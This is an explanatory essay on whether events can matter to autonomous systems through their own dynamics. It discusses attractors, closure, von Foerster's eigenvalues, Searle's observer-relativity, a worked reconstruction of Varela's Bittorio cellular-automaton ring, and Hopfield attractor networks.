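# How external events come to matter to an autonomous system through its own dynamics

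## What it would mean for an event to matter to a system itself

When someone presses a key on a computer keyboard, the key sends a number, and software matches the number to a letter using a table that people wrote. If the user switches from an English to a French layout, the key that used to give a "q" now gives an "a", and the machine runs equally well either way. By contrast, many bacteria swim towards sugar, absorb it and live on it, though nobody wrote a table that pairs sugar with food.

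Something nevertheless makes sugar, but not an inert dye, important to the bacterium. Researchers in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind have tried to explain what it is since the middle of the twentieth century. They focus on autonomous systems, whose own processes produce and sustain the organisation that makes them the systems they are. One answer is that such a system's own dynamics, in particular the stable states it keeps returning to, determine which events matter to it. Another is that its past, above all natural selection, determines this. A sceptic can reply that nothing matters to a bacterium, and that biologists attribute significance to events because they find it useful to talk that way. Theorists have debated the question using cases as different as a ring of simulated cells, devised by the biologist Francisco Varela,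 and a bird that hides food.

### States, attractors and closure

A burning candle can be described roughly by two quantities, the temperature at the wick and the rate at which wax vapour reaches the flame. Any pair of values is a state of the candle, and the set of all possible pairs is its state space. The state changes because heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off heat. In still air, a newly lit candle may flare or gutter for a few seconds, but it soon reaches a steady flame, and it returns to that flame after a light puff of breath. An attractor is a state, cycle or set of states that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. The steady flame is an attractor, though strictly only over the minutes in which the candle hardly shortens. The cold, unlit candle is another. The starting states that lead to the steady flame make up its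 basin of attraction, and those from which the wick cools and any flame goes out make up the basin of the unlit candle.

A perturbation is an outside event that triggers a change in a system, but the system's own make-up determines what that change is. For example, the same puff of air bends a tall flame, extinguishes a small one and has no effect on an unlit candle.

The rule f takes a system's state at one moment to its state at the next, so that x(t) = f(x(t−1)). The basin of an attractor is the set of all states x from which repeatedly applying f leads to that attractor. A perturbation shifts x to x + d. The shift dies away if x + d is still in the same basin, but if x + d is in another basin, the system goes to that basin's attractor instead.

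A system's dynamics can sort events by their lasting effects. A candle flame recovers from most puffs of air within a second or two, but a few put it out for good, and no one has to label the puffs beforehand. The idea that attractors determine what matters to a system starts from this observation. But a marble in a bowl also has an attractor, and hardly anyone thinks that anything matters to the marble, so having an attractor is not enough for events to matter to a system.

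The marble lacks operational closure, in which every process of a network depends on, and is needed by, other processes of the same network. Varela (1997) described it as a "circular reflexive interlinking process, whose primary effect is its own production". In *The Enactive Approach*, the philosophers Di Paolo and Thompson give a procedure for finding it. An investigator picks some processes and interferes with them one at a time. If stopping process A makes process B stop, she draws an arrow from A to B. If interfering with A only alters B, she draws nothing. For example, turning down a thermostat only changes a room's temperature, while unplugging the air conditioner stops the temperature from being regulated. If she finds a set of processes in which each has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member, that set is operationally closed.

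A candle flame is closed in this sense because its heat vaporises the wax and the vapour fuels the burning, so if either the vapour or the burning stops, the other does too. A closed system can still depend on things it does not produce. The flame needs oxygen from the room, much as a plant needs sunlight.

Some closed networks are trivial. In a cellular automaton (a grid of cells, each of which changes by a fixed rule according to the state of its neighbours), a patch of resting cells can keep one another at rest indefinitely. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add a second condition, precariousness: without the network, its processes would run down. Burning wax meets this condition as well, so a candle flame arguably counts as autonomous by this definition. This can be taken as an objection to the definition or as a reason not to expect too much of it. Di Paolo and Thompson attribute a perspective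 of its own only to a system that also has a capacity for self-regulation, which Di Paolo named adaptivity.

The last term is structural coupling, a history of interaction in which a system and its surroundings each trigger changes in the other without determining what those changes are. If a candle burns near a leaky window for an evening, the draught bends the flame, which melts the wax on one side. The wick then starts to lean, and this changes how the next draught affects the flame. The flame also warms the air and so alters the draught. Structural coupling is central to enactivism, the school to which Di Paolo and Thompson belong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the school's founders defined cognition as the bringing forth of "domains of significance" through activity conditioned by the organism's past interactions with its environment.

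### Von Foerster and the cosine key

The physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster (2003) connected this sort of settling with perception, in a talk that he first gave in 1976 for the eightieth birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget. He began with a loop. A creature's sensations depend on its movements, s = S(m), and its movements depend on its sensations, m = M(s). Put the two together and sensation depends on sensation: s = S(M(s)). Piaget had described a similar circle between a subject's observations and the subject's ways of coordinating them. Von Foerster compressed it by writing "obs" for everything observed and "COORD" for all the coordinating operations, which gives

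obs(t) = COORD(obs(t−1)).

The creature's current observation results from applying its operations, COORD, to its previous observation. If this step repeats without end, the expression becomes COORD(COORD(COORD(…))), in which the starting observation no longer appears. Removing one layer from this infinite expression leaves it unchanged, so any value on which the process settles must satisfy obs = COORD(obs). Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, from the German *eigen*, "own". He called a way of behaving that stays the same under this process an eigenbehaviour.

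A pocket calculator shows the effect, with the cosine key in place of COORD, though this example is not von Foerster's. If the calculator is set to radians, as in ThatsMaths' *Tap-tap-tap the Cosine Button* (2015), pressing the key repeatedly brings any starting number towards the same limit. From 0 the display goes to 1, then 0.540, 0.858, 0.654 and 0.793, overshooting by less each time. According to MathWorld, the limit's nickname, the Dottie number, comes from a French professor who noticed that her calculator always ended up there. Cook (2024), in *Pressing the cosine key over and over*, started from 0 on a computer and found that the output stayed at 0.7390851332151607 after 90 steps.

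*The Dottie Number* (Paulson, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that pressing a calculator's cosine key repeatedly leads from any real starting number to the Dottie number, the one number that equals its own cosine. The first press brings any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the second brings it into the range from 0.54 to 1. In that range the cosine curve is never steeper than about 0.84, so each further press shrinks the distance to the Dottie number. If somebody types in a different number halfway through, further presses still lead to it.

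Unlike the cosine key, von Foerster's own examples show that an attractor can be a cycle and that an eigenvalue need not be an attractor. Repeatedly halving a number and adding one leads to 2 from any start: 4 becomes 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. But repeatedly raising e to the power cos x leads, from almost every start, to an endless cycle between 2.4452 and 0.4643. A third number, about 1.303, reproduces itself exactly, so it is an eigenvalue. It is not an attractor, because the smallest deviation from it grows until the process joins the cycle. In *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, the complexity researcher Rocha (1996) proposes that an eigenvalue "can be seen as an attractor", but this is true only of stable eigenvalues.

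The operation determines which stable values exist. Von Foerster gives the example of the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which is true with either "thirty-one" or "thirty-three" in the blank. With "consists of" in place of "has", only "thirty-nine" makes the sentence true, and with "is composed of", no number does.

He also took the fact that the starting value drops out of the infinite expression as a sign that the simple link between input and outcome is lost. This is correct for the cosine key, which has only one basin, but not in general. A candle has two basins, and its starting state still determines whether it ends up burning or cold.

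When a person picks up a cup in the dark, her fingers move, the pressure on them changes, and that change alters the movement, until her hand reaches a grip that further small movements leave as it is. Von Foerster proposed that what we call an object is a "token" for stable behaviour of this kind. The person has only this stability, and never compares the cup with her grasp of it from some third position. Von Foerster also noted that stable values resemble objects in several respects. They are discrete even where the input is continuous, because small deviations disappear, and they can combine, as pieces of chalk broken in two are still pieces of chalk. The mathematician Louis Kauffman, in *Eigenform*, defends the idea but insists that it does not deny an underlying reality from which the objects come.

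Von Foerster saw that objects now looked "exclusively subjective". He proposed that an object becomes objective when one subject acknowledges another subject like himself and the two can refer to the object in common. This may work for people referring to a cup, but it doesn't help with a bacterium, which doesn't acknowledge other subjects.

Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) applied the idea to biology. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, the book extended the circular organisation of the living cell to nervous systems and immune networks. Rocha reports that Varela used eigenbehaviour to describe how the closed loop of sensing and moving in a nervous system produces regularities that the animal perceives as objects. With closure as the general notion, COORD can be whatever a closed network does to its own state, not only an operation performed by a thinker. One can then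 ask of any such network which outside events its stable behaviour absorbs and which events change that behaviour.

### Significance and content

Rocha concludes that a system can classify only those aspects of its interactions with the world that lead to some internally stable state, and that nothing else is accessible to it. If he is right, a system's attractors limit what can make a difference to it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whom Rocha quotes in *Selected Self-Organization and Evolutionary Constructivism*, goes further and treats the attractors of the bacterium *E. coli* as its knowledge of its world. He holds that the bacterium clearly "knows" its world, since it swims up a glucose gradient, and that in some sense it has a representation of that world.

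Claiming that an event has significance for a system is different from claiming that a state of the system has content. An event has significance for a system if it makes a difference that counts for the system, whether or not the system represents the event. A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Either can occur without the other. Carbon monoxide in a bedroom matters a great deal to a sleeper who is unaware of it. Someone may correctly believe that a distant town hall has an even number of chairs, even though this makes no difference to her. The bacterium swims towards glucose and lives on it, which supports the claim that glucose has significance for it. We would need a further argument to show that anything inside the cell represents glucose as lying ahead.

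Rocha distinguishes a system's dynamics, the attractors of those dynamics, and the use of the attractors to stand for something in the environment. He denies that any description of the dynamics and attractors alone will explain the "standing-for". He seems right, because stability relates a state to the process that keeps restoring it, whereas standing for something relates a state to a thing outside the system and can be in error. For example, 0.739 is stable under repeated presses of a calculator's cosine key, but it doesn't stand for anything.

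Attractors do not guarantee significance either. Rocha notes that a classification has survival value only if similar events in the world lead to the same basin and the events it sorts are relevant. A system could have many stable states that divide up its surroundings in a way that does it no good.

Theorists differ in which of the two claims they defend. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that basic cognition consists in establishing relevance, not in representing states of affairs, so they defend the claim about significance and leave content for later. Teleosemantic theories, which derive content from biological function, address content directly.

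### Relative to what?

Everyone in this debate agrees that sugar is significant only relative to something, but "relative" covers at least three different situations. A puff that puts out a birthday candle is harmless to a torch because the two flames are organised differently. Two candles from the same mould may respond differently to the same draught because of their history, if one has spent an evening by the window and its wick leans. And a candle in a window may signal to a smuggler offshore that the coast is clear, which depends on what the smugglers have agreed. They can switch to a lantern without changing how the candle burns.

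In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) distinguishes between intrinsic and observer-relative features. An object's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but the same object is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. As a rough test, Searle asks whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. People's attitudes are an exception, because they are intrinsic features of the people who have them even though they could not exist without sentient beings. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, keeps the distinction but renames intrinsic features "observer-independent". The meaning of a keystroke is clearly observer-relative by this test, and Searle thinks computation in general is too.

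A claim about an observer-relative feature can still be true or false regardless of anyone's opinion. Searle separates two senses of "objective". A judgment is epistemically objective if facts settle it however anyone feels about it, such as a judgment about where Rembrandt lived in 1632. A thing is ontologically objective if, like a mountain and unlike a pain, it exists whether or not any subject experiences it or has attitudes towards it. Being a screwdriver is ontologically subjective because it depends on people's attitudes towards the object, but it is still epistemically objective that a particular object is a screwdriver, and anyone who denies it is mistaken.

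If sugar's significance for a bacterium is a fact about how the cell is organised, it does not depend on an observer. "Glucose sustains this cell" states a relation between two things, but that alone does not make it observer-relative. "The moon causes the tides" also states a relation, and Searle gives it as an example of an intrinsic fact. Glucose sustained bacteria long before anyone was there to notice. Such a fact is system-relative, meaning that it depends on how the system is organised, so an observer can discover it but cannot choose it.

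Searle would still resist the next step, from "glucose sustains the cell" to "glucose is good for the cell". He holds that all functions, even the heart's, are observer-relative, so they exist only in relation to conscious beings. It is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood and that the animal dies without it. Calling pumping the heart's *function* adds a standard of success and failure, which on his account biologists supply because they value life. If people instead valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, he argues, a noisier heart would be a better heart.

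Enactivists reply that an organism supplies the standard itself. It exists only as long as its own processes keep it going, so the importance of its continuation doesn't depend on a biologist's interest, whereas it matters whether a stone holds down papers only because its owner cares. This is a real difference between organisms and stones, but it is less clear whether it is enough for events to matter to the organism. Searle could answer that self-maintenance is one more arrangement of causes. The candle gives him some support, because a flame also exists only as long as its processes keep it going, and it would be odd to feel sorry for it when it goes out. Anyone who sides with the enactivists needs to explain what the bacterium has that the flame lacks.

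### Four questions to put to a case

When someone claims that an event matters to a system itself, four questions help show how much of the claim the evidence supports.

1. What lasting difference does the event make inside the system? A new number typed into the calculator makes none, once the user has pressed the cosine key another ninety times. A breath that puts out a candle does make one. A lasting difference is not sufficient for significance, since a dent in a car door lasts for years, but an account that rests on a system's dynamics has to start by pointing to some difference in them.

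2. Who fixed the system's boundary, variables and coupling? Somebody who describes a candle by its temperature and its vapour has picked two quantities out of many, and the biologist Humberto Maturana, Varela's co-author, stressed the observer's part in all such descriptions. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that the investigator chooses which processes to study. They deny that she chooses whether those processes form a closed network, although she may miss it. The boundary that this method yields can be surprising. Some insects and spiders breathe under water from an air bubble trapped in the hairs of the abdomen, and on the enactive view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the bubble becomes part of what sustains the animal's closed network. In a computer simulation, by contrast, a programmer has written in every variable, and Di Paolo and Thompson grant that a model of an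 autonomous system is no more autonomous than a model of a river is wet.

3. Can things go better or worse for the system? For the calculator they cannot: 0.739 is where the process ends up, and it is no improvement on 0.540. Attractors alone will not supply the standard, because a cold candle is as stable as a burning one and a dead animal is a good deal more stable than a live one. Some further fact has to pick out one region of the state space as the one that the system has a stake in.

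4. Can the system be wrong? This is the test for content. A calculator with a faulty chip displays wrong cosines, but they are wrong by the standard of the people who built it. Suppose that a bacterium swims towards a useless chemical that resembles sugar. It has made a mistake only if some state inside it was supposed to indicate sugar, and the dispute is then over where that "supposed to" comes from.

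## Varela's ring of cells and the "odd sequence recogniser"

A bacterium has so many interacting parts that it is hard to identify the step at which sugar begins to matter to it. Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, described a system small enough to follow completely. He wrote the paper for a meeting on whether immune system molecules work as signs. He thought semiotics, the study of signs, described many signs but did not explain how anything becomes one. He compared it to taxonomy before the theory of natural selection, when naturalists could sort species but not explain their diversity.

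Varela proposed a mechanism that combines operational closure with structural coupling. Since no designer decides what a molecule means to a cell, he wanted to describe the cell as a closed network, not as a device that turns inputs into outputs, and then follow its encounters with its surroundings. He claimed that the history of these encounters determines what is relevant to the cell. He found that most people accepted the idea of closure, but that his account of meaning stayed "veiled in a cloud of mystery", so he built an example.

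### The ring and its surroundings

The example is a ring of 80 cells, each either active (1) or inactive (0). All the cells change together, in discrete steps. Every cell in a given ring follows the same rule, which determines its next state from its own present state and those of its left and right neighbours. Varela specifies the rule as a pair of boolean functions, one for when the cell is active and the other for when it is inactive. Each function takes the two neighbours' states (00, 01, 10 or 11) and returns a 0 or a 1, so four digits list its outputs and eight define the whole rule. He considers only functions that treat left and right alike, which leaves six digits free and so 64 possible rules.

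Closure comes from joining the ends. No cell is an input to the ring or an output from it, and whatever a cell does affects only other cells. The ring starts in a random state and then runs by itself. Varela sorts the results into four classes, drawing on a survey by the physicist Stephen Wolfram:

- In the first class, every cell ends up active or every cell ends up inactive.
- In the second, the ring settles into a fixed pattern in which some cells stay active and others stay inactive.
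- In the third, it settles into a repeating cycle of two or more patterns.
- In the fourth, it goes on changing with no regularity that anyone can detect.

He then drops the ring into "a milieu of random 0's and 1's", as one might drop a cell into a chemical soup. When a cell of the ring meets a 0 or a 1, that value replaces the cell's state, and the ring continues under its usual rule. Varela calls the ring, together with this form of coupling, Bittorio.

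Whether an encounter has a lasting effect on a ring depends on the ring's class. Like the calculator's cosine key, a ring of the first class has only one place to settle, so it returns there after any disturbance. A ring of the second or third class has many places to settle, and an encounter can shift it permanently from one to another. Varela concludes that only the second and third classes can give interesting results.

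His reason for excluding the fourth class is different and more doubtful. A chaotic ring looks random both before and after the encounter, so he calls the effect "simply invisible". But one changed cell may send such a ring through a series of states that it would otherwise never have visited. That would be a lasting difference, even if nobody could see it in the printout. Varela requires the patterns before and after an encounter to be "stable and distinguishable", which raises the question of who must distinguish them. Requiring only that the encounter move the ring from one repeating cycle to another might remove the need for an observer, but it wouldn't exclude chaotic rings. An 80-cell ring has a finite number of states (2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴), so even a chaotic one must eventually repeat itself, though perhaps only after a very long time.

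### What the two rings respond to

In one of the two rings Varela describes in detail, a single perturbation at a cell switches the ring from one stable pattern to another, and a second perturbation at the same cell switches it back. The ring therefore ends up changed only after an odd number of perturbations. Varela says it singles out the finite odd sequences from all those it might encounter, and calls it an "odd sequence recognizer".

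The other ring follows the rule 01101110. According to Varela, it changes its pattern only when one cell is perturbed twice in succession. Taken literally, this means that a third perturbation has to undo what the second did. He shows several encounters at different places on the same ring, which is possible because each has only a local effect. The responses of both rings follow from the rule and the form of coupling he chose, and he did not program either ring to detect odd sequences or pairs.

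An online transcription of the chapter gives the first ring's rule as 1001000, which is one digit short. *The Embodied Mind* (Varela, Thompson and Rosch, 1991) reuses the example, and its figure gives all eight digits, 10010000. The working below is a reconstruction by hand from the full code, not Varela's own.

The first four digits, 1001, define a function that returns 1 when a cell's two neighbours are in the same state and 0 when they differ. The last four, 0000, define a function that always returns 0. One function applies to active cells and the other to inactive ones, but the code does not show which is which. Wolfram numbered all 256 rules of this type, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes his numbering as the one everybody uses. A rule's number is its outputs for the eight possible neighbourhoods, listed from 111 down to 000 and read as a binary number. Varela's code is therefore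 rule 132 if the first function applies to active cells, and rule 33 if it applies to inactive ones.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next state under rule 132 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell's next state under rule 33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under rule 132, an inactive cell stays inactive whatever its neighbours do. An active cell stays active if its neighbours match and otherwise switches off. Suppose that the whole ring is inactive and that one cell meets a 1 and later a 0. Each row below shows the same seven cells:

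```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0    before any encounter
0 0 0 1 0 0 0    the middle cell meets a 1
0 0 0 1 0 0 0    one step later, and at every step after that
0 0 0 0 0 0 0    the middle cell meets a 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0    one step later, and at every step after that
```

The active cell stays active because its neighbours match (both are inactive). When it meets a 0 it switches off, and it can't switch itself on again. So, as Varela reports, one change has a lasting effect and a second change undoes it.

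Rule 33 gives the same result in a less obvious way. Under this rule, the cells of an inactive ring all switch on at the next step, off at the one after, and so on for ever. Changing the state of one cell creates a small region that blinks out of step with the rest indefinitely. A second change at the same cell brings the whole ring back into step, either at once or within three steps, depending on the phase of the blinking.

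The result does depend on the background. Under rule 132, suppose that a cell next to an active one meets a 1:

```
0 0 1 0 0 0 0    a stable pattern with one active cell
0 0 1 1 0 0 0    the cell to its right meets a 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 0    one step later: both have switched off
0 0 0 1 0 0 0    the same cell meets a 1 again
0 0 0 1 0 0 0    one step later, and at every step after that
```

Each of the two adjacent active cells has one active and one inactive neighbour, so both switch off. The second change then makes a new mark one place to the right of the old one. An even number of changes has therefore left the ring in a new state.

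This exception is common. A row of adjacent active cells loses one cell from each end at every step, so a row with an odd number of cells shrinks to a single cell, which persists, while an even row vanishes. If each cell in the ring is equally likely to start on or off, about 13 of the 80 cells should end up active. About 24 more should end up next to one of these, and the odd-and-even result fails at those cells. An entirely active ring is worse. It is stable until one cell switches off, and then the remaining row of 79 shrinks to a single active cell on the opposite side of the ring.

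The second code, 01101110, is harder to reconstruct. Its last four digits mean "active unless both neighbours are active" if the inputs run from 00 to 11, but "active if either neighbour is active" if they run the other way. It is also unclear which half of the code applies to active cells, so there are four possible readings. Under at least two of them, a single encounter can permanently change some stable patterns. Either Varela used one of the other readings, or his result about pairs also depends on the starting pattern.

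### One change under several descriptions

The odd-and-even account meets another difficulty if "perturbation" means any encounter. On Varela's own account of the coupling, the value that a cell meets replaces the cell's state, so an inactive cell that meets a 0 does not change. By the odd-and-even account, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 should all leave the ring unchanged, because each contains two encounters. But on an inactive ring under rule 132, 01 and 11 both leave the cell active, since only the last value counts. If 0s and 1s are equally common in the surroundings, a sequence of any length, odd or even, has a one in two chance of leaving the ring changed.

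The claim is true if it covers only effective encounters, meaning those that change the cell they reach. If the cell starts inactive, its effective encounters must alternate between 1 and 0, beginning with a 1, so the cell is active exactly when it has had an odd number of them. It is also active exactly when the last value it met was a 1. Under rule 132 on an inactive background, "has met an odd number of effective perturbations" and "keeps the last value met" therefore describe the same behaviour for every possible sequence, and no experiment on the ring could tell them apart.

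A light switch is like this. If a hall light was off this morning and is on now, people must have changed its position an odd number of times since then. It also follows that the last person to use it turned it on. We could call the switch an odd-number recogniser, but this would tell us little about the switch, since anything with two states is in its other state after an odd number of changes. (Rule 33 also has a description in terms of the last encounter, though a clumsier one. Once the ring has settled, it bears a mark if the last value met differed from the value that the rest of the ring had at that moment.)

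Simultaneous encounters would make a better case for calling the ring a recogniser of odd numbers. Varela tried these and found "rich and interesting behaviors", but he gives no details. Suppose that five adjacent cells of an inactive ring all meet a 1 at the same moment. Under rule 132, the row shrinks from five active cells to three and then to one, which stays. A row of six shrinks to four, then two, then none. The ring does sort these events into odd and even, since rows of three, five and seven each leave exactly one active cell, and nobody has to decide which encounters to count. But this sorting can also be described another way. A row has an odd number of cells exactly when it has a middle cell, and the middle cell is the one that survives. The dynamics are the same whether we say the ring has recognised that the number is odd or that the row has a middle.

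Some events make a lasting difference to the ring and others don't, and this is true under any description of the ring. A claim about content fails, though, because it needs one description to be the right one. Suppose that an inactive cell meets a 0 and then a 1, and ends up active. If being active means "odd number of encounters", the cell's state is wrong, because there were two, but if it means "the last value was a 1", the state is right. Nothing in the ring favours either reading, so nothing in it determines whether the cell's state is mistaken.

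Varela and colleagues are more careful than the phrase "odd sequence recognizer" suggests. They deny that Bittorio recovers a ready-made world through a representation, and they call odd sequences a regularity with which it "covaries". They also say it performs a minimal interpretation, in the broad sense of bringing forth a set of distinctions from a background. But when two descriptions are true of exactly the same events, a ring that covaries with one also covaries with the other, so covariation gives no reason to prefer either description.

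### What the ring lacks

Bittorio's stable patterns are also less like attractors than they seem. Under rule 132, any pattern in which no two active cells are adjacent is stable, and an 80-cell ring has about 5 × 10¹⁶ such patterns. But any single encounter that changes a cell permanently changes the settled pattern. An inactive cell that is switched on stays on if it has no active neighbours. If it does have one, it extinguishes at least one of its neighbours. An active cell that is switched off stays off. So the ring never returns to its earlier stable pattern after one effective encounter, and the encounters that leave the pattern unchanged are mainly those that changed no cell in the first place.

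None of these patterns is better for the ring than any other, because Bittorio remains a ring whatever states its cells are in, even if they all go blank. An encounter that switches off half its active cells therefore does it no harm.

Bittorio's closure is also weaker than the kind that Di Paolo and Thompson later required. If one cell is frozen, its neighbours may change what they do, but they keep updating, with the frozen cell's fixed value as one of their inputs. Under Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure, there would therefore be no arrow from the frozen cell to its neighbours. The ring isn't precarious either, because the computer keeps every cell running whatever pattern the ring is in.

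These requirements came later, and Varela never said the ring could flourish or suffer. But he did say that it selects "what is relevant for the system itself", and that claim needs some support beyond the fact that certain changes last, since footprints last in wet cement and we don't usually think they are relevant to the cement.

### Relevance and the observer

Varela writes that the system recognises "out of its own autonomy what is significant and how it is so". A few lines later he says that once we have described closure and coupling, "the emergence of a world of relevance becomes apparent to an observer". If relevance appears only to an observer, it is hard to see how it comes from the ring's own autonomy.

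The two remarks need not conflict, because "apparent" can mean that an observer discovers the relevance rather than creating it. On this reading, part of what Varela reports about Bittorio is system-relative. Given the rule and the coupling, an isolated active cell persists under rule 132 whatever Varela decides. The keyboard differs in this respect because people can reassign its letters.

But Varela did choose this rule out of 64, and he decided to perturb one cell at a time. He also says that he chose replacement from "the many forms" the coupling could have taken. If every encounter had instead switched the cell to its opposite state, whatever value the encounter carried, the ring would have responded to odd numbers of encounters on an inactive background exactly as he describes. His result fits this coupling better than the one he defined. The ring and its rule would have been the same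 under either coupling, so the ring's closure alone does not determine what it responds to. In a living cell, much of the coupling happens through membrane receptors that the cell makes itself, whereas Bittorio's coupling came entirely from its designer.

Varela and colleagues answer that they "did not design Bittorio to be an odd sequence recognizer". That is true and relevant, since they supplied the rule and the coupling without writing in the outcome. But an unplanned response shows only that the designer didn't choose it. Someone who builds a wall to keep out the wind may find that it also casts a shadow on the lawn at four o'clock, but it doesn't follow that four o'clock is significant to the wall.

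### Closure against coupling

A further objection comes from within enactivism. *The Embodied Mind* introduces Bittorio to illustrate how an autonomous system brings forth a world, but the same book says that cognitive structures emerge from "recurrent sensorimotor patterns that enable action to be perceptually guided". Bittorio has no such patterns. It can't act on its surroundings, so nothing it does ever changes what it meets next. Even if it could act, its surroundings are random and hold no regularities for it to exploit. Structural coupling is supposed to run in both directions, and here it runs in only one. (*Bittorio revisited* (2019) later studied coupling in which the environment has dynamics of its own as well.)

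The critics trace this to a tension in the theory that Varela developed with Maturana. The two biologists separated the operations inside a closed network from the relations between the network and its surroundings, which only an observer can see. Inside Bittorio, cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. A description of this internal operation doesn't include the fact that a 1 from outside started a particular change, because that fact concerns the relation between the ring and its milieu. The "odd sequence" belongs to this relation too, since it is a fact about a history of encounters. If closure is the whole explanation, the source of a change seems irrelevant, and it becomes hard to say how the system has a world at all. But if coupling helps to constitute cognition, as many enactivists now hold, then what matters is partly a relation that the older theory assigned to the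 observer.

This tension is real, and the objection shows that Bittorio is a poor model of perception. A system that perceives by acting has to affect what it senses, which Bittorio does not do, and the critics have since built simulated robots that do. But the objection does not show that a system's own dynamics can never determine what matters to it. That glucose sustains a bacterium is also a fact about a relation, and it is true whether or not anyone observes it.

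The best defence of Bittorio is that Varela never meant it to model perception, or an organism of any kind. He calls it "in some sense minimal" and warns against reading it as a model of any specific kind of cellular recognition. He says he has proposed "a mechanism and not a recipe". To apply it to a real case, an investigator has to find out how the system is closed, what its stable states are and how it is coupled to its surroundings. Varela had the immune system in mind. Immunologists usually began with the foreign molecule and asked which cells it selected, whereas he wanted them to begin with the network of immune cells and ask which molecules could change its state. He notes that Niels Jerne, who proposed the network theory of immunity, had emphasised the "eigen-behaviors" of the immune system, the same idea that von Foerster applied to perception. Starting with the network seems a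 sound method, because a list of foreign molecules won't show which of them the network will respond to.

Varela and colleagues likewise deny that such simple closure and coupling are enough for a system "to experience a world", so it is no objection to them that the ring has no experience, body or means of acting. But on the same page they say that closure and coupling "suffice to bring forth a world of relevance for a system", so the doubt about relevance remains. They then argue that if even Bittorio has a minimal kind of significance, cells, brains and immune systems must have far richer kinds. This inference works only if the ring has some significance of its own. If it has only lasting marks, the argument establishes only that living cells have more complicated lasting marks. Sugar may still matter to a bacterium, but that would have to be because of something the ring lacks, such as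 the bacterium's need for food to stay alive.

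## A trained attractor network and the question of who chose its stable states

Changing a single cell of Varela's ring usually changes its settled pattern permanently. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that returns to its settled pattern after a small disturbance. Its settled patterns are therefore attractors in the full sense, and its builder can choose many of them in advance.

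Hopfield wanted a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. His example is the reference for a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier. Entering "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve it, and ideally even the misspelling "Vannier" would work. If the full reference is an attractor and the fragment lies in its basin, the network retrieves the reference just by settling.

### Four units and one stored pattern

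Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1. (Hopfield's first paper used 1 and 0, but the version with signs in UC San Diego's *Rate-based Recurrent Networks* is easier to work by hand.) A connection with a certain weight joins each pair of units. To store a pattern ξ in a network of N units, the builder sets the weight between units i and j to

W(i,j) = ξ(i) × ξ(j) / N.

The weight between two units is positive if they have the same state in the pattern and negative if they differ. To store several patterns, the builder adds up the weights that each pattern would give. This is the Hebb rule, named after Donald Hebb, who suggested that connections between neurons change according to how much the neurons fire together.

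The network then runs by itself. Its units update one at a time, in random order. To update, a unit multiplies the state of each other unit by the weight of the connection between them and adds up the results. It becomes +1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 if the total is negative.

Suppose that four units, with no connections to themselves, store the pattern + + − −. The weight between the first two units is 1/4, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −1/4. Start the network at + + + −, where only the third unit is wrong. When that unit updates, its total input is −1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −3/4, so it switches to −1 and completes the pattern. The other units stay as they are whenever they update. Each unit takes its stored value if most of the other three match the pattern, and the opposite value otherwise.

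Now start at + + + +, where the first two units match the pattern and the last two do not. If the third unit updates first, its total is −1/4, so it switches and the network goes on to + + − −. If the first unit updates first, its total is also −1/4. It switches too, and the network goes on to − − + +, the mirror image of the stored pattern. The 16 possible starting states divide up as follows:

| Units that match the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network settles |
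|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | stored pattern |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | either, depending on which unit updates first |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | mirror image |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | mirror image |

So five states lead to the pattern, five lead to its mirror image, and six belong to neither basin outright.

The energy in the table is a number that Hopfield defined for every state of the network, by analogy with the physics of magnets:

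E = −½ Σ W(i,j) × S(i) × S(j),

where S(i) is the present state of unit i and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. In the example, each pair of units contributes −1/4 if the two stand in the same relation as in the stored pattern (alike or different), and +1/4 if they do not. A unit switches only when its state and its total have opposite signs, or when its total is exactly zero, which cannot happen here. Every such switch lowers the energy. Since there are only 16 states, the network must eventually reach one from which no switch is possible.

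This proof requires the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i, which is unreasonable for real neurons, according to UC San Diego's notes. Hopfield therefore also simulated 30 units with random, unequal weights. Most runs still reached a stable state, though a few ended in a simple cycle or wandered within a small region.

### Whose error is the mirror image?

The network settles on − − + +, which nobody stored, as readily as on the stored pattern. Suppose the stored pattern encodes a picture with two dark squares on the left and two light ones on the right. A user who enters a badly damaged copy of the picture and gets back its negative would call the result an error.

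According to UC San Diego's notes, users can remove this error by agreeing to treat one unit as a sign and to reverse all the others whenever it is −1. Then − − + + is another way of writing the stored pattern, although nothing in the network has changed. Hopfield also counted mirror images as successes. After storing five patterns in 30 units, he listed ten "nominal" stable states, and about 85 per cent of random starts ended in one of them. Another 10 per cent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and the rest ended very close to a nominal state.

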